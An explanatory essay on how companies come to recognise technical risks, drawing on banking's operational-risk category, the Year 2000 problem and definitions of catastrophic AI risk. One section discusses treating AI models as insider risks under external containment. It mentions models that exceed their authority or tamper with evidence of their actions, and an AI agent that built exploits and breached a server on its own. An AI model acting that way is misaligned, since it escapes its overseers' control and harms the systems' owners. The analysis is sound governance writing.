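# How technical risks become, or fail to become, corporate priorities

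## What it means for a company to recognise a risk

Large companies routinely manage some technical risks. Many have an executive and a budget for computer security, and their boards discuss it regularly. Privacy is now handled in much the same way. In the late 1990s, firms spent heavily on the Year 2000 problem, the danger that programs which stored the year as two digits would fail when 1999 ended. Other technical risks remained low priorities even though experts had documented them for years, such as pandemics before 2020 and the dependence of power grids and telephone networks on satellite timing signals. Sociologists of risk and organisational researchers have long tried to explain the difference. The same question now applies to catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause mass death or comparably large damage through misuse, failure or loss of human control.

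Institutional recognition is the degree to which an organisation names a risk, assigns it an owner, funds work on it, reports on it and lets it constrain decisions. The term is more precise than "priority", since an executive can call a risk a priority in a speech and spend nothing on it.

### Hazards, risks and categories

A hazard is anything that can do harm: a wet floor, a solvent, a flaw in a program. A risk also involves uncertainty and somebody who has something to lose. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the US government's definition of risk, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", and advises staff to write each risk down as a short scenario. In one of its examples, a building crew cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable, so a data centre loses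 its connection and the financial systems go down. The crew's digger is the hazard, and the risk is the whole chain of events, with its likelihood and impact.

A risk category is a label under which staff group many such scenarios, such as "access control" or "supply chain". This looks like clerical work, but it decides what people at the top can see. Forty depots may each list the same danger in their own words, and nobody at headquarters will add the forty entries together unless they carry the same label. (The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's "risk object", a thing that people have come to treat as the source of a particular harm, is a related idea about an earlier step.)

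The official definition also covers only effects on the organisation's own objectives. An injury to strangers therefore counts only if the company has made avoiding it an objective, or if the injury leads to a lawsuit, a lost customer or a fine.

### Who does what

Corporate governance is the arrangements by which a company's board, executives and owners direct it and hold it to account. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) describes the usual division of labour in its *Three Lines Model*. The board answers to shareholders and other interested parties. It decides the company's risk appetite, meaning how much of each kind of risk the company will accept, and gives the executives responsibility for running the business and the money to do it. Many boards assign closer oversight of audit or risk to a committee of directors.

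Below the board, the managers who make and sell things remain responsible for the risks their work creates. Specialists help them: safety officers, compliance lawyers, the security team, and sometimes a chief risk officer with direct access to the board. These specialists monitor risks and raise objections, but they are part of management and never fully independent of it. Internal auditors are supposed to be independent of management. Their head reports to the board, which hires and fires that person and can meet them without executives present. The auditors also don't vouch for work they recently ran.

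Companies track risks in a risk register, a list with one row per risk. In the template that Quinn and colleagues offer, each row holds a description, a category, estimates of likelihood and impact, the "exposure" that results from combining the two, a planned response with its cost, a named owner and a status. Staff merge the registers for single systems into registers for divisions, then rank the entries to produce a risk profile, a short list of the most significant risks for the people who run the enterprise. Most entries drop out along the way, as intended. Directors use the profile to set spending ceilings and decide which projects to speed up, delay or cancel.

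Leaders then have to communicate their wishes back down the company in terms specific enough for staff to act on. Quinn and colleagues contrast a statement of risk appetite, that email should work for the large majority of the day, with a statement of risk tolerance, that no interruption in core hours may last more than five minutes. An engineer can tell when a system has exceeded the five-minute limit.

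The last document is the annual report, where a listed company tells investors in the "risk factors" section what could harm it. Directors have to weigh the duty to inform investors against the wish to keep sensitive information from competitors and attackers.

Hutter and Power point out in *Organizational encounters with risk* that the appetite for risk a company shows in its actions may have little to do with the one stated in its manuals, and that directors often see risks differently from their staff. A full risk register is therefore weak evidence of how a company will act on those risks, or of whether its directors and staff see them the same way.

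### Five levels of recognition

The arrangements just described suggest five degrees of recognition, though no standard defines such degrees. An outsider could in principle test for each.

1. Named: the risk has its own entry or category in the company's documents.
2. Owned: one identifiable person answers for it.
3. Funded: it has money or staff that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.
4. Reported: information about it goes regularly to the board, or to investors and regulators.
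5. Binding on decisions: it can stop or change something the company wanted to do, such as a launch, a contract or a deadline.

A company can record a risk and assign it an owner without funding the remedy. At one depot of a hypothetical warehouse company, forklifts reverse across a strip of floor that lorry drivers cross on foot to get their papers signed. Everybody there knows about the danger. After a near miss, the safety officer enters it in the site register as a possible collision, likely once in five years, that would kill or cripple one person. The register lists the depot manager as the risk's owner. A railing and a separate walkway would cost £60,000, which the depot does not have, so the manager asks head office for the money and may wait years for it.

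If head office pays, the directors may still hear nothing, because the group's safety report counts injuries and nobody has yet been hurt. Suppose someone adds near misses to the report, and the board sees them every quarter. Then, in the week before Christmas, the gate in the railing breaks, and the repair will take two days. Recognition has stopped at the fourth level if the manager may keep the bay open, and reaches the fifth if the bay has to close even with lorries queuing outside.

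The levels need not come in this order. A depot may have installed a railing before anyone kept a risk register, in which case the company funded a safeguard without having named the risk. Public reporting in particular can happen without the other levels, or be missing when they are present. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies publish about AI risks, treats disclosure as an imperfect proxy because a firm may manage a risk but keep quiet about it to protect a competitive advantage, or disclose one as a symbolic gesture and do nothing. Counts of disclosures are evidence of the fourth level and, at most, the first. The best evidence of the fifth is a decision in which the company gave something up, and companies seldom publish those.

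### How large is catastrophic?

A company can recognise "catastrophic AI risk" at every level and still mean something much smaller than its critics do. A low threshold appears in a law of the State of California, *California SB 53* (2025). There a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

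- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out lawful activity by the federal government and risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. It also leaves out slow damage spread over thousands of small events, however large the total.

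The threshold of 50 people is largely arbitrary. An earlier draft of the California bill, which a committee of the State Assembly analysed, set it at more than 100. New York's legislators also started at 100 in the RAISE Act, then adopted California's figure, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Developers use several definitions of catastrophic risk at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, uses California's numerical thresholds but counts only deaths. The company's own *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical threshold. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Anthropic deals with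 statutory definitions in separate documents.

Researchers tend to set an even higher threshold for calling a risk catastrophic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a scale whose top level began at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale intangible harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "catastrophic" only for harms that affect about a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery, and puts existential risks, which don't allow recovery, in a more severe class.

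| Source | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of California, SB 53 | catastrophic risk | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | systemic risk | more than 50 dead | $1 billion |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | severe harm | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Saeri and colleagues, expert survey | catastrophic harm | more than 1 million dead | more than $100 billion |
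| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | catastrophic risk | about 10% of humanity affected | no figure |
| Anthropic | catastrophic risk | no figure | no figure |

The survey's figure for deaths is 20,000 times the Californian law's figure for casualties, but its figure for money is only 100 times higher. That works out to $20 million per casualty in the law's definition and $100,000 per death in the survey's. An incident that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under the law but as "substantial" on the experts' scale, a class that covers 1 to 99 casualties and ranks below "severe".

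Any probability of "catastrophe" should be read with the survey's threshold in mind. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would meet that threshold, and is surely easier to imagine than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and that experts may have relied on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

### Why some dangers get attention

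The simplest explanation of why a society worries about one danger and neglects another is that attention follows measured harm. In *The Songlines of Risk*, Jasanoff (1999) describes the realist view behind this explanation, which holds that risks are tangible products of natural and social processes, that experts can measure them, and that institutions that fail to control them lack knowledge, competence or will. Her main example is Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, who argued in 1992 that American regulators spent enormous sums on negligible risks because public fears set their agenda. Breyer wanted an insulated body of experts to set priorities instead. Realists who argue this way concede that attention often does not follow harm, and they have to treat each exception as a malfunction.

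A worse problem is that the measurements can be wrong. *Public Responses to Technological Risks* (Freudenburg and Pastor, 1992) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 reactor study, which concluded that a falling meteorite was more likely to kill the average citizen than a nuclear power plant was. When analysts later compared the study's detailed estimates with operating experience, every observed value fell outside its 90 per cent confidence bands, which should have contained about nine in ten. Analysts could make this comparison because reactors had an operating record. A harm that has never happened has no such record, so its "measured harm" is an estimate from a model.

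The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that any society faces more dangers than it can attend to, and that its members pick out those that threaten their way of living together or that let them blame people they already distrust. Comparisons between countries give this some support. Jasanoff notes that the French tolerate nuclear power better than the Germans do, and that Americans fear cancer more than the British but accept biotechnology more readily than Danes, though the facts of nature are the same in every country. The theory explains protest groups less well. Douglas and Wildavsky attributed environmental campaigners' alarm to a "sectarian" outlook, whereas the case studies that Freudenburg and Pastor review mostly found angry but rational people who had led fairly conservative private lives until someone proposed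 a waste site nearby.

A more general objection to all accounts of risks as social constructions is that they give no way to tell when a risk is underrated. If indifference to asbestos in one decade and alarm in another are just two cultural selections, nobody can call the indifference a mistake, although people were dying from asbestos exposure. This objection defeats the strong version of constructionism, and it matters for corporate priorities because asking why a well-documented risk stayed marginal assumes that it deserved more attention. The objection does not apply to a weaker version, in which the dangers are real and only the selection of which ones get attention is social. Douglas herself held a similar view. Jasanoff's criticism of risk models also depends on the weaker version, because it assumes that exposures exist whether or not anyone models them. She objects that the models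 rarely capture several routes of exposure or the combined effect of several substances, and so understate the risk.

The weaker version also provides a usable test. An organisation underrates a risk when it gives the risk less recognition than the evidence available at the time would have justified by the standards it applies to its other risks.

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote about risk across society as a whole. In *Risk Society*, published in English in 1992, he argued that the most important dangers today are by-products of industry itself, that they call experts' authority into question, and that controlling them demands a new kind of politics. Critics have challenged his picture of rich and poor sharing the same exposure. Freudenburg and Pastor give one reason, which is that poor rural areas are asked to host toxic waste plants that seem too dangerous for wealthier or more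 crowded places. Beck's theory is also too broad to explain why companies prioritise some risks over others. Flawed software and fragile timing systems are both manufactured risks in his sense, but many large companies have a chief officer responsible for the first and almost nobody responsible for the second.

Roger Kasperson and colleagues came closer to a mechanism in 1988, when they first published their framework for the social amplification of risk. News of a hazard passes through scientists, journalists, agencies and campaign groups, who can each strengthen or weaken the signal. The public response then has further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new rules. This explains how a small accident can transform an industry. But "amplification" implies that there is a true level of risk to amplify, and Douglas had already faulted research on risk perception for taking that level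 for granted. The framework is also much better at labelling outcomes than at predicting them. The gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984 killed more than 3,000 people immediately, yet Hutter and Power cite an argument that its long-term impact was ambivalent at best. Kasperson's term for a weakened signal is attenuation, but the term doesn't explain why the signal weakened.

All four accounts concern whole societies. Hutter and Power argue that organisations are the critical agents, because people define, measure and manage hazards mostly inside them, and a further filter operates there. They cite James March and Zur Shapira, who found that managers seem to ignore very improbable outcomes, however grave the consequences. On a risk register, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $100 billion has the same exposure, $10 million, as a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million. A manager of the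 kind March and Shapira describe will plan for the smaller loss and ignore the larger one, even if they accept all the figures.

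## How a hazard becomes a named category: operational risk in banking

A manager who compares exposures on a risk register chooses among risks that someone has already defined and entered. In 1992, Stephen Hilgartner, the sociologist who introduced the term "risk object", described what this earlier work involves.

### Objects, harms and links

Hilgartner broke a risk down into three parts: an object that people hold responsible (the "risk object"), a harm it might do, and a causal link between the two. People have to establish each part, as Boholm and Corvellec (2015) explain in *The role of valuation practices for risk identification*. They have to pick the object out of its surroundings and treat it as one thing, say what harm they fear, and show how the object could cause it, with a laboratory test, a statistical model or just a plausible story. Boholm and Corvellec add a fourth part,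 the "object at risk", which is the thing of value that could be damaged. The same thing can play either role. A dog, for example, is a risk object to the postman, but an object at risk to its owner when a lorry comes down the street.

Anyone who wants to dismiss a risk can attack any of these parts, and the link is often the easiest target. Hardy and Maguire (2020), in *Organizations, risk translation, and the ecology of risks*, studied two decades of argument in Canada and Australia over bisphenol A, a chemical in baby bottles and the linings of food cans. In 1993 scientists listed it as a possible hormone disruptor. Endocrinologists and toxicologists disagreed about the link. Endocrinologists, who study hormones, reported effects at very low doses. Toxicologists, who work on the principle that a larger dose does more harm, called the methods unvalidated and pointed to failed attempts at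 replication.

The endocrinologists slowly gained ground. In 2012 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published guidance on how to identify such chemicals from standard tests. By 2013 the European Union, the United States, China and several other countries had banned baby bottles made with bisphenol A. The dispute had been about which tests could detect the chemical's effects, and critics could keep challenging the link until scientists and regulators agreed on those tests.

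A danger can have all its parts and still be left off the risk register. Boholm observed the planning of a Swedish railway line in 2007 and 2008. At one meeting, about 15 officials and consultants had to write down risks on sticky notes, which became a list of 125 risks. When somebody asked about risks the Rail Administration could not influence, such as the weather, an official replied that they should concentrate on what the planning could influence. That was a reasonable instruction for people planning a railway, but if every organisation follows it, no list will include a danger that no single organisation can influence.

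### Name, definition, procedure

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, has studied what organisations do with a danger once they take it up. Managers cannot act on a general sense that things might go wrong. A name lets them group scattered problems. A definition sets out which problems count and who is responsible for them, and a procedure, such as a form or a calculation, produces something that a meeting can decide on. Power later called the result organised uncertainty. Somebody is now responsible for dealing with the uncertainty, though it may be as large as before.

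Power (2003) developed the argument in *The Invention of Operational Risk* using a case from banking. "Invention" refers to the category, and Power doesn't suggest that fraud was new.

### From leftover to category

Banks have always lost money through theft, broken machinery and clerks who paid the wrong person. Until the 1990s, different departments handled these problems separately. Risk specialists dealt with credit risk, the chance that borrowers don't repay, and market risk, the chance that prices move against the bank. Anything else was grouped under "other risks" or not called a risk at all.

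The label mattered because of the rules on capital. A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors whose standards national authorities put into force, set the minimum at 8 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. According to Power, the best rationale for the figure was that it roughly matched what most banks already held. Banks complained that the minimum was crude, and in 1996 the Committee let them use their own models for market risk. As the calculations for measured risks improved, it became harder to overlook the risks they left out.

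Meanwhile, the London bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 after Nicholas Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid the losses from unauthorised trades. Power thinks operational risk was already developing as a category before the collapse, rather than originating with Leeson. An American accounting body had used the term "operations risk" in 1991, and the Basel Committee was already reconsidering the scope of its 1988 rules. Barings and a similar scandal at Daiwa, a Japanese bank, became the standard examples later, once the category existed.

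The dates mostly support Power's account. In the annual reports of ten large banks, operational risk generally first appears as a topic from 1998, three years after Barings collapsed, and only two of the banks mentioned it earlier. If the collapse had been enough by itself, the term should have appeared in the reports for 1995 and 1996. The sample is small, however, and Power admits it was not systematic. It also can't show how willingly bankers would have accepted the new category without a failed bank as an example.

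The Committee took years to define the category. By 2001 it had settled on losses from failures of internal processes, people and systems, or from external events, and had excluded damage to reputation and bad strategy. Power, borrowing from Mary Douglas, reads this boundary as partly a rule about blame. Nobody can sensibly blame the head of information security for poor marketing. A payment error is the fault of the people who run the payment system, whereas hidden trading on the scale of Barings reflects on the senior managers who failed to notice it. Each widening of the definition therefore brought more people's work under scrutiny. Hilgartner had already argued more generally that redefining a risk often changes who has the right or duty to act on it.

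Several professions gained from the new category. Internal auditors had little standing in the banks of the 1980s, and operational risk gave them a voice. Lawyers began to present their advice as the management of "legal risk", and consultants sold masterclasses. By 1998 half the banks in a Basel Committee survey had an operational risk manager independent of the business lines. At the Royal Bank of Scotland, the operational risk manager reported to the same director as the heads of credit and market risk.

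In terms of the five levels of recognition, the leftover risks had acquired a name, owners and a place in annual reports. The Committee then required banks to hold capital against them.

### What the capital charge measured

The Committee first proposed setting the new charge at 20 per cent of a bank's existing minimum capital, then cut it to 12 per cent after negotiations with the industry. The economist Charles Goodhart, whom Power quotes, suspected that the charge was partly a smokescreen, an add-on to replace the capital that banks would save once the rules measured their other risks more finely.

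Basel II, as bankers call the new rules, offered three methods of rising sophistication. In the simplest, the basic indicator approach, the charge was 15 per cent of average annual gross income over three years. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/48/EC* (2006) made this law in the European Union and defined the income as net interest income plus net non-interest income. The Bank for International Settlements' *Basic indicator approach* adds that years with zero or negative income drop out of the average altogether. In symbols:

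K = 0.15 × (G₁ + … + Gₙ) ÷ n

Here K is the charge, each G is the gross income for a year in which gross income was positive, and n is the number of those years among the last three.

The table shows the charge for a hypothetical bank under three scenarios for its second year. The bank earned £400 million in the first year and £480 million in the third.

| Gross income in the middle year | Years counted | Average | Charge |
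|---|---|---|---|
| £440 million | 3 | £440 million | £66 million |
| £20 million | 3 | £300 million | £45 million |
| minus £50 million | 2 | £440 million | £66 million |

If a bad year leaves the bank's income just above zero, the charge falls by £21 million, but if income drops slightly further, to zero or below, the charge returns to its previous level. Neither change depends on how likely the bank is to suffer a fraud.

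The formula only roughly measures how much business a bank does, and it has no term for the quality of the bank's controls. If one bank checks every trade the same evening and another with the same income lets its traders keep their own records, both hold £66 million in capital. Guernsey's financial regulator, the GFSC, warned that gross income is a proxy and can understate the exposure of banks with low margins. A bank that handles the same number of payments at half the margin would hold half the capital, even though it has just as many chances to send money to the wrong place.

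This also limited how much the charge could influence decisions. A bank on the simplest method could reduce its charge by earning less or by qualifying for a more advanced method, which required good controls, but not by hiring another auditor. Supervisors could separately demand more capital from a bank with weak controls, which threatened a careless manager more directly than the formula did.

In preliminary findings summarised by KPMG (2014), the Basel Committee found that the simpler methods on average set capital too low for a wide range of banks, because exposure does not rise in a straight line with revenue. Supervisors had often used those methods as a benchmark for the advanced ones, so the error could spread to them too. The Committee's *Operational risk* (2014) proposed to replace gross income with a "Business Indicator", another measure of a bank's activity that the Committee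 considered statistically superior.

Since January 2023, the rules published by the Bank for International Settlements have contained a single standardised approach based on that indicator of business volume. The rate applied to the indicator rises with the bank's size, from 12 to 18 per cent. A larger bank's losses over ten years can now also raise or lower its charge, unless the national supervisor chooses to exclude them. Most of the calculation still depends on the volume of business.

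### Whether a risk has to be measurable

A catastrophe that has never happened can still become a corporate priority, so the saying managers often repeat, that they can't manage what they can't measure, isn't strictly true.

Operational risk is a counterexample to the claim that a risk must be measurable before a company puts someone in charge of it. The Basel Committee conceded in its early studies that banks' internal measurement of operational risk was "still in the dark". Its 1998 survey of 30 banks found that large losses were too rare to yield a usable series of figures, yet half the banks already had an operational risk manager.

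Reputational risk is similar. Power's *Risky business*, a short article for accountants, argues that it is difficult to manage because almost anything can damage a reputation, so managing it would mean managing everything. Executives took it up anyway, but the Basel definition excluded it, so it never entered the operational risk charge.

Together the cases suggest a weaker condition. A risk can get a name and an owner without a number, but once money depends on a formula, somebody has to supply a number that the parties will accept. The number doesn't have to be good, since fifteen per cent of income was used for more than a decade. However, both cases come from banking, where supervisors could impose a figure and banks were used to holding capital against formulas. Software companies aren't used to this, and their finance directors would have less reason to accept an arbitrary percentage.

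Power describes two attitudes to numbers among risk managers. "Calculative idealists" want figures that represent the true cost of a risk and are based on plenty of data, as in market risk, where analysts can check a model against later prices. "Calculative pragmatists" use scores mainly to direct attention. The American bank Bankers Trust and the Australian bank ANZ used scorecards to divide capital among their units, which reminded line managers that risky work had a cost. The pragmatists' approach is the only one available for an unprecedented danger, but events can never show that a score of 4 should have been a 7. Idealists can be more confident when they are wrong. In February 2001 the risk officer of the energy company Enron published an article called "Aiming for a Single Metric", and the company went bankrupt that December.

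The demand for data also shifted the category towards frequent, modest losses. The collapse of Barings had drawn attention to operational risk, but such disasters were too rare to fill a database, so banks gathered what their systems already recorded, such as processing errors and credit card fraud. Staff had mixed motives for reporting. An operating unit might hide a near miss that would raise its capital charge, while another department might exaggerate one to win a bigger budget. Banks pooled their loss records to ease the shortage of data, but pooled figures reveal less about any particular bank, and the advanced methods were meant to measure each bank's own risk. The frequent losses were worth managing because they could add up to large sums, but a bank could become much better at preventing card fraud without being any safer from a rogue trader like Leeson.

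### Absorption, and AI models as insiders

Operational risk got its own category. A company can instead file a new risk under a category it already has, which is called absorption here. Absorption is quick because the existing category already has an owner, a budget and procedures.

Hardy and Maguire describe a process very close to absorption, which they call risk translation. Organisations that could not tell whether bisphenol A was dangerous turned the question into one they knew how to handle. Retailers treated the chemical as a threat to their reputation. A Canadian chain withdrew products containing it in 2007, and Australian shops followed in 2010 even though Australian regulators had concluded that it posed no risk. Absorption can therefore produce action well before experts agree, but the action depends on the category an organisation chooses. Shops withdrew the bottles that worried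 customers, while the chemical's manufacturers, who had classed it as a regulatory risk, argued against restrictions.

Hardy and Maguire go further and suggest that companies work out their interests only after they have translated the risk. On this view, manufacturers that had seen a threat to their reputation might have developed substitutes instead. This seems overstated, because a company that sells a chemical has an obvious reason to fear a ban before it translates the risk.

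The most prominent recent attempt to absorb a new risk into an existing category concerns AI. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published on 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposes that companies treat advanced AI models as insider risks. In computer security, an insider risk is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee, who may do damage out of malice, by mistake or because an attacker has taken over their account. Nadella (2026) argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and that companies have spent decades learning how to live with such actors. He does not claim that models are malicious.

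The remedies follow from the category. Companies should give each model limited privileges, put boundaries around it and log every meaningful action in a record that people can read and nobody can alter. The controls must sit outside the model, a principle that Nadella traces to 1970s information security. No model should be the sole check on its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella repeated the proposal to a Commonwealth Bank audience in Sydney in November, as Neely (2026) reports in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*. Neely, an adviser on corporate governance, adds that companies normally decide separately how able an employee is and what that employee may sign, but that most settle both questions for an AI system with a single click.

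In Hilgartner's terms, the link in this proposal is the model's permissions, which a security officer can inspect. A company can cut off a model's access to the payroll without settling whether the model has goals. The proposal covers much of what people mean by loss of control, including a model that exceeds its authority or tampers with evidence of what it did. Nadella also wants companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, a stricter assumption than most companies make about their staff.

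The category leaves out several things, starting with "the hard problem of alignment", which is how to get a model to pursue what its makers intend. Nadella openly sets this problem aside, so containment has to hold whatever the model is trying to do. Nadella accepts that more advanced models will need more advanced containment, but nobody can promise that containment will keep up. Controls on human insiders also get help from outside the computer system, because employees work at human speed and risk losing their careers or going to prison. An employee is also one person, whereas the same model may run in thousands of companies, and a flaw in it could surface in all of them in the same week. Nadella's advice not to depend on a single model protects one company's important work, but it does much less for an economy in which every company spreads its work over the same three models.

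Some dangers originate outside the company. Neely mentions a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group on an AI agent that read security patches, built working exploits from them and breached a server without human direction. To the server's owner, the agent was an ordinary outside attacker, and limits on the owner's own models would have made no difference. Other dangers involve no breach. An authorised user may ask a model for help with a weapon, or a company may hand its decisions over to models one at a time, with a manager approving every request for access, until nobody on the staff could take them back.

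Experience with operational risk also suggests that security teams would probably fill their monthly reports with blocked requests and misconfigured permissions, because these are frequent and easy to log. Card fraud filled the banks' databases in much the same way.

Nadella asks companies to tell the people affected when a system fails, but an insider-risk entry, like the rest of the register, normally counts harm to outsiders only as a loss to the company. A company worth £2 billion can lose at most £2 billion, so its register will show the same figure whether a model only bankrupts the company or also kills a million people.

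## What a fixed deadline does: the Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, mostly threatened companies themselves. A firm that ignored it risked being unable to send invoices or open its factory gates. By the late 1990s, companies had set up dedicated offices, budgets and progress reports for the problem, and boards had taken it up before any disaster occurred. Yet programmers had known about the fault for at least twenty years.

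### How two digits caused the fault

Programmers in the 1960s often stored data on punched cards with 80 columns, and saved space by omitting the century from dates. Martyn Thomas, who led international work on the problem at the consultancy Deloitte, explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the habit persisted mainly because programmers didn't expect their programs to last until 2000.

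Storing years as two digits works until a calculation spans 1 January 2000. Suppose a bank lent £1,000 in 1995 at 6 per cent simple interest and worked out the interest due in 2000.

| | Four-digit years | Two-digit years |
|---|---|---|
| Length of loan | 2000 − 1995 = 5 years | 00 − 95 = −95 years |
| Interest due | £1,000 × 0.06 × 5 = £300 | £1,000 × 0.06 × (−95) = −£5,700 |

With two-digit years, the bank's records show that it owes its borrower £5,700.

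Programmers had two main ways to fix the fault. They could expand every year to four digits, which meant changing the data and all the connected systems together. Or they could leave the data alone and add a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. This method, called windowing, was cheaper, but under that rule the fault comes back in 2020.

Storing years as two digits caused errors well before 2000, some of them in programs that handled future dates. In the late 1980s, the British retailer Marks & Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its computer read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1992 a school in Minnesota invited Mary Bandar, who was 104, to join a class of four-year-olds, because subtracting her birth year, recorded as "88", from 92 gave an age of 4.

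### From programmers to boards

Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer operator at IBM, noticed the Year 2000 problem in the late 1970s and told his manager. In an oral history published by Columbia Engineering, de Jager recalls the manager replying that the problem was 22 years away and somebody would fix it by then. In 1993 the trade magazine *Computerworld* published an article by de Jager under the title "Doomsday 2000". He says people laughed at him at first.

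Technical staff took the warnings seriously long before executives did. Thomas cites a British survey of 535 organisations from May 1995, in which 70 per cent of IT managers but only 15 per cent of senior managers were fully aware of the problem. Only 8 per cent of the organisations had fully audited their systems.

Auditors helped to close this gap. By 1997 most audit firms had written to clients to say they would need proof that all critical systems would work through 2000. Without it, auditors might not be able to approve the accounts on the assumption that the company would stay in business. Thomas says these letters set off a flurry of activity.

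Customers and business partners wanted assurances too. In January 1997, the British Standards Institution published four rules for handling dates, and companies increasingly wrote them into contracts. Visa prepared to fine banks whose terminals rejected cards expiring in 2000. Some suppliers took advantage by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers had to buy replacements.

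The US government added pressure. President Clinton set up a President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion under John Koskinen, and the Senate created a special committee chaired by Robert Bennett, who had already introduced a bill to make listed companies disclose their Year 2000 problems. In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which protected companies from liability for honest mistakes in information they shared about the fault. IR Impact's *Countdown continues* reported that a 1999 law capped punitive damages in some lawsuits over Year 2000 failures and gave companies time to make repairs before a case could proceed.

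Directors also had a personal reason to ask management about the problem, because asking was an easy way to protect themselves against a lawsuit. FindLaw's *Disclosure of Year 2000 Problems and Securities Liability* describes a general duty of directors to make inquiries when the circumstances would alert a reasonable director to the need. Once the newspapers were full of the problem, no director could plausibly claim to be unaware of it.

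### What companies told investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, rarely gives guidance on a single issue, but it did so for the Year 2000 problem. *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 5*, which SEC staff revised in January 1998, told companies to judge whether the problem was material as though they were making no repairs. A company therefore couldn't keep quiet just because it expected to finish the repairs in time. The staff also asked for a timetable, an estimate of any material costs, and specific language instead of boilerplate.

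Unger (1998) reported the results to the Senate in June, in *Testimony of Laura S. Unger, SEC Commissioner*. In early 1997, only 10 per cent of annual reports contained the phrase "Year 2000". It appeared in 25 per cent of the quarterly reports that followed the first version of the bulletin, and in 70 per cent of annual reports after the January revision.

The content of these disclosures was much weaker. SEC staff read the filings of 1,023 companies, selected because they mentioned the problem, and found that 64 per cent gave no timetable more specific than a phrase such as "in time". Only 22 per cent estimated the cost, and 67 per cent said that the problem was not material. If the sample was typical of the 70 per cent of annual reports that mentioned the problem, only about a quarter of all annual reports contained a specific timetable (36 per cent of 70 per cent).

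The Commission responded with stricter guidance, the SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998), which said that the problem was probably material for "the vast majority of companies". That December the staff compared earlier and later filings from 349 companies and wrote to 973 others that had said nothing. The SEC reported the comparison to Congress in 1999:

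| What the company disclosed | Annual report for 1997 | Quarterly report to September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Completion dates for stages of the repair | 6% | 74% |
| Future repair costs | 19% | 60% |
| Exposure to other companies' failures | 32% | 87% |
| Worst-case scenario | 0% | 68% |
| Contingency plans | 0% | 59% |

The guidance probably caused much of this change, because the biggest gains came on points it specifically required. But by the second set of filings, the deadline was also nine months closer, and companies had had more time to work out their costs.

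Shareholders seem to have applied little pressure. Cisco's head of investor relations said that most institutional investors weren't asking about the problem, and it didn't come up when Ericsson met international analysts in October 1998, according to IR Impact's *Millenium nightmare*. In Britain, where regulators asked for disclosure but didn't check for it, only 25 per cent of 400 leading companies had mentioned the problem in their annual reports by August 1998. Many more were surely working on it by then, so the low figure reflects reporting habits more than a lack of repairs.

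### Why executives listened

In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) argues that what a company does depends on which issues its decision-makers attend to. They can attend to only a few at once, and which ones they notice depends more on the situation they are in than on their personal characteristics. The company's rules, resources and relationships determine those situations. Ocasio calls them channels, and most are mundane, such as a committee meeting, a budget request or a quarterly report. The agenda, the people in the room and the deadline for a reply affect what decision-makers notice.

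In 1995 the date fault was on the agenda of IT departments and hardly anywhere else. Directors could not ignore it once auditors raised it in their letters, because a listed company has to produce audited accounts every year. The SEC's guidance had the same effect through the annual report. Neither the auditors nor the SEC had discovered anything about the fault that programmers didn't already know.

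Ocasio also says that decision-makers attend to both issues and "answers", the courses of action available to them. By the late 1990s, executives could get a standard answer to the Year 2000 problem, which was to list their systems, evaluate them, and repair or replace the faulty ones.

This theory can easily become circular, since any issue that executives took up must have reached them through some channel. The Year 2000 case is more informative than most because the British survey shows that people inside companies already knew about the problem two years before the auditors wrote. But press coverage was growing over the same period, so the executives' response can't be attributed to the letters alone.

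The organisational researchers Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford studied how issues reach executives from below, a process they call issue selling. Managers compete for their superiors' attention, and their chances depend on how they present an issue, whom they involve and when they raise it. De Jager's first attempt was weak in all three respects, because he went alone to his manager with a technical fault that was 22 years away.

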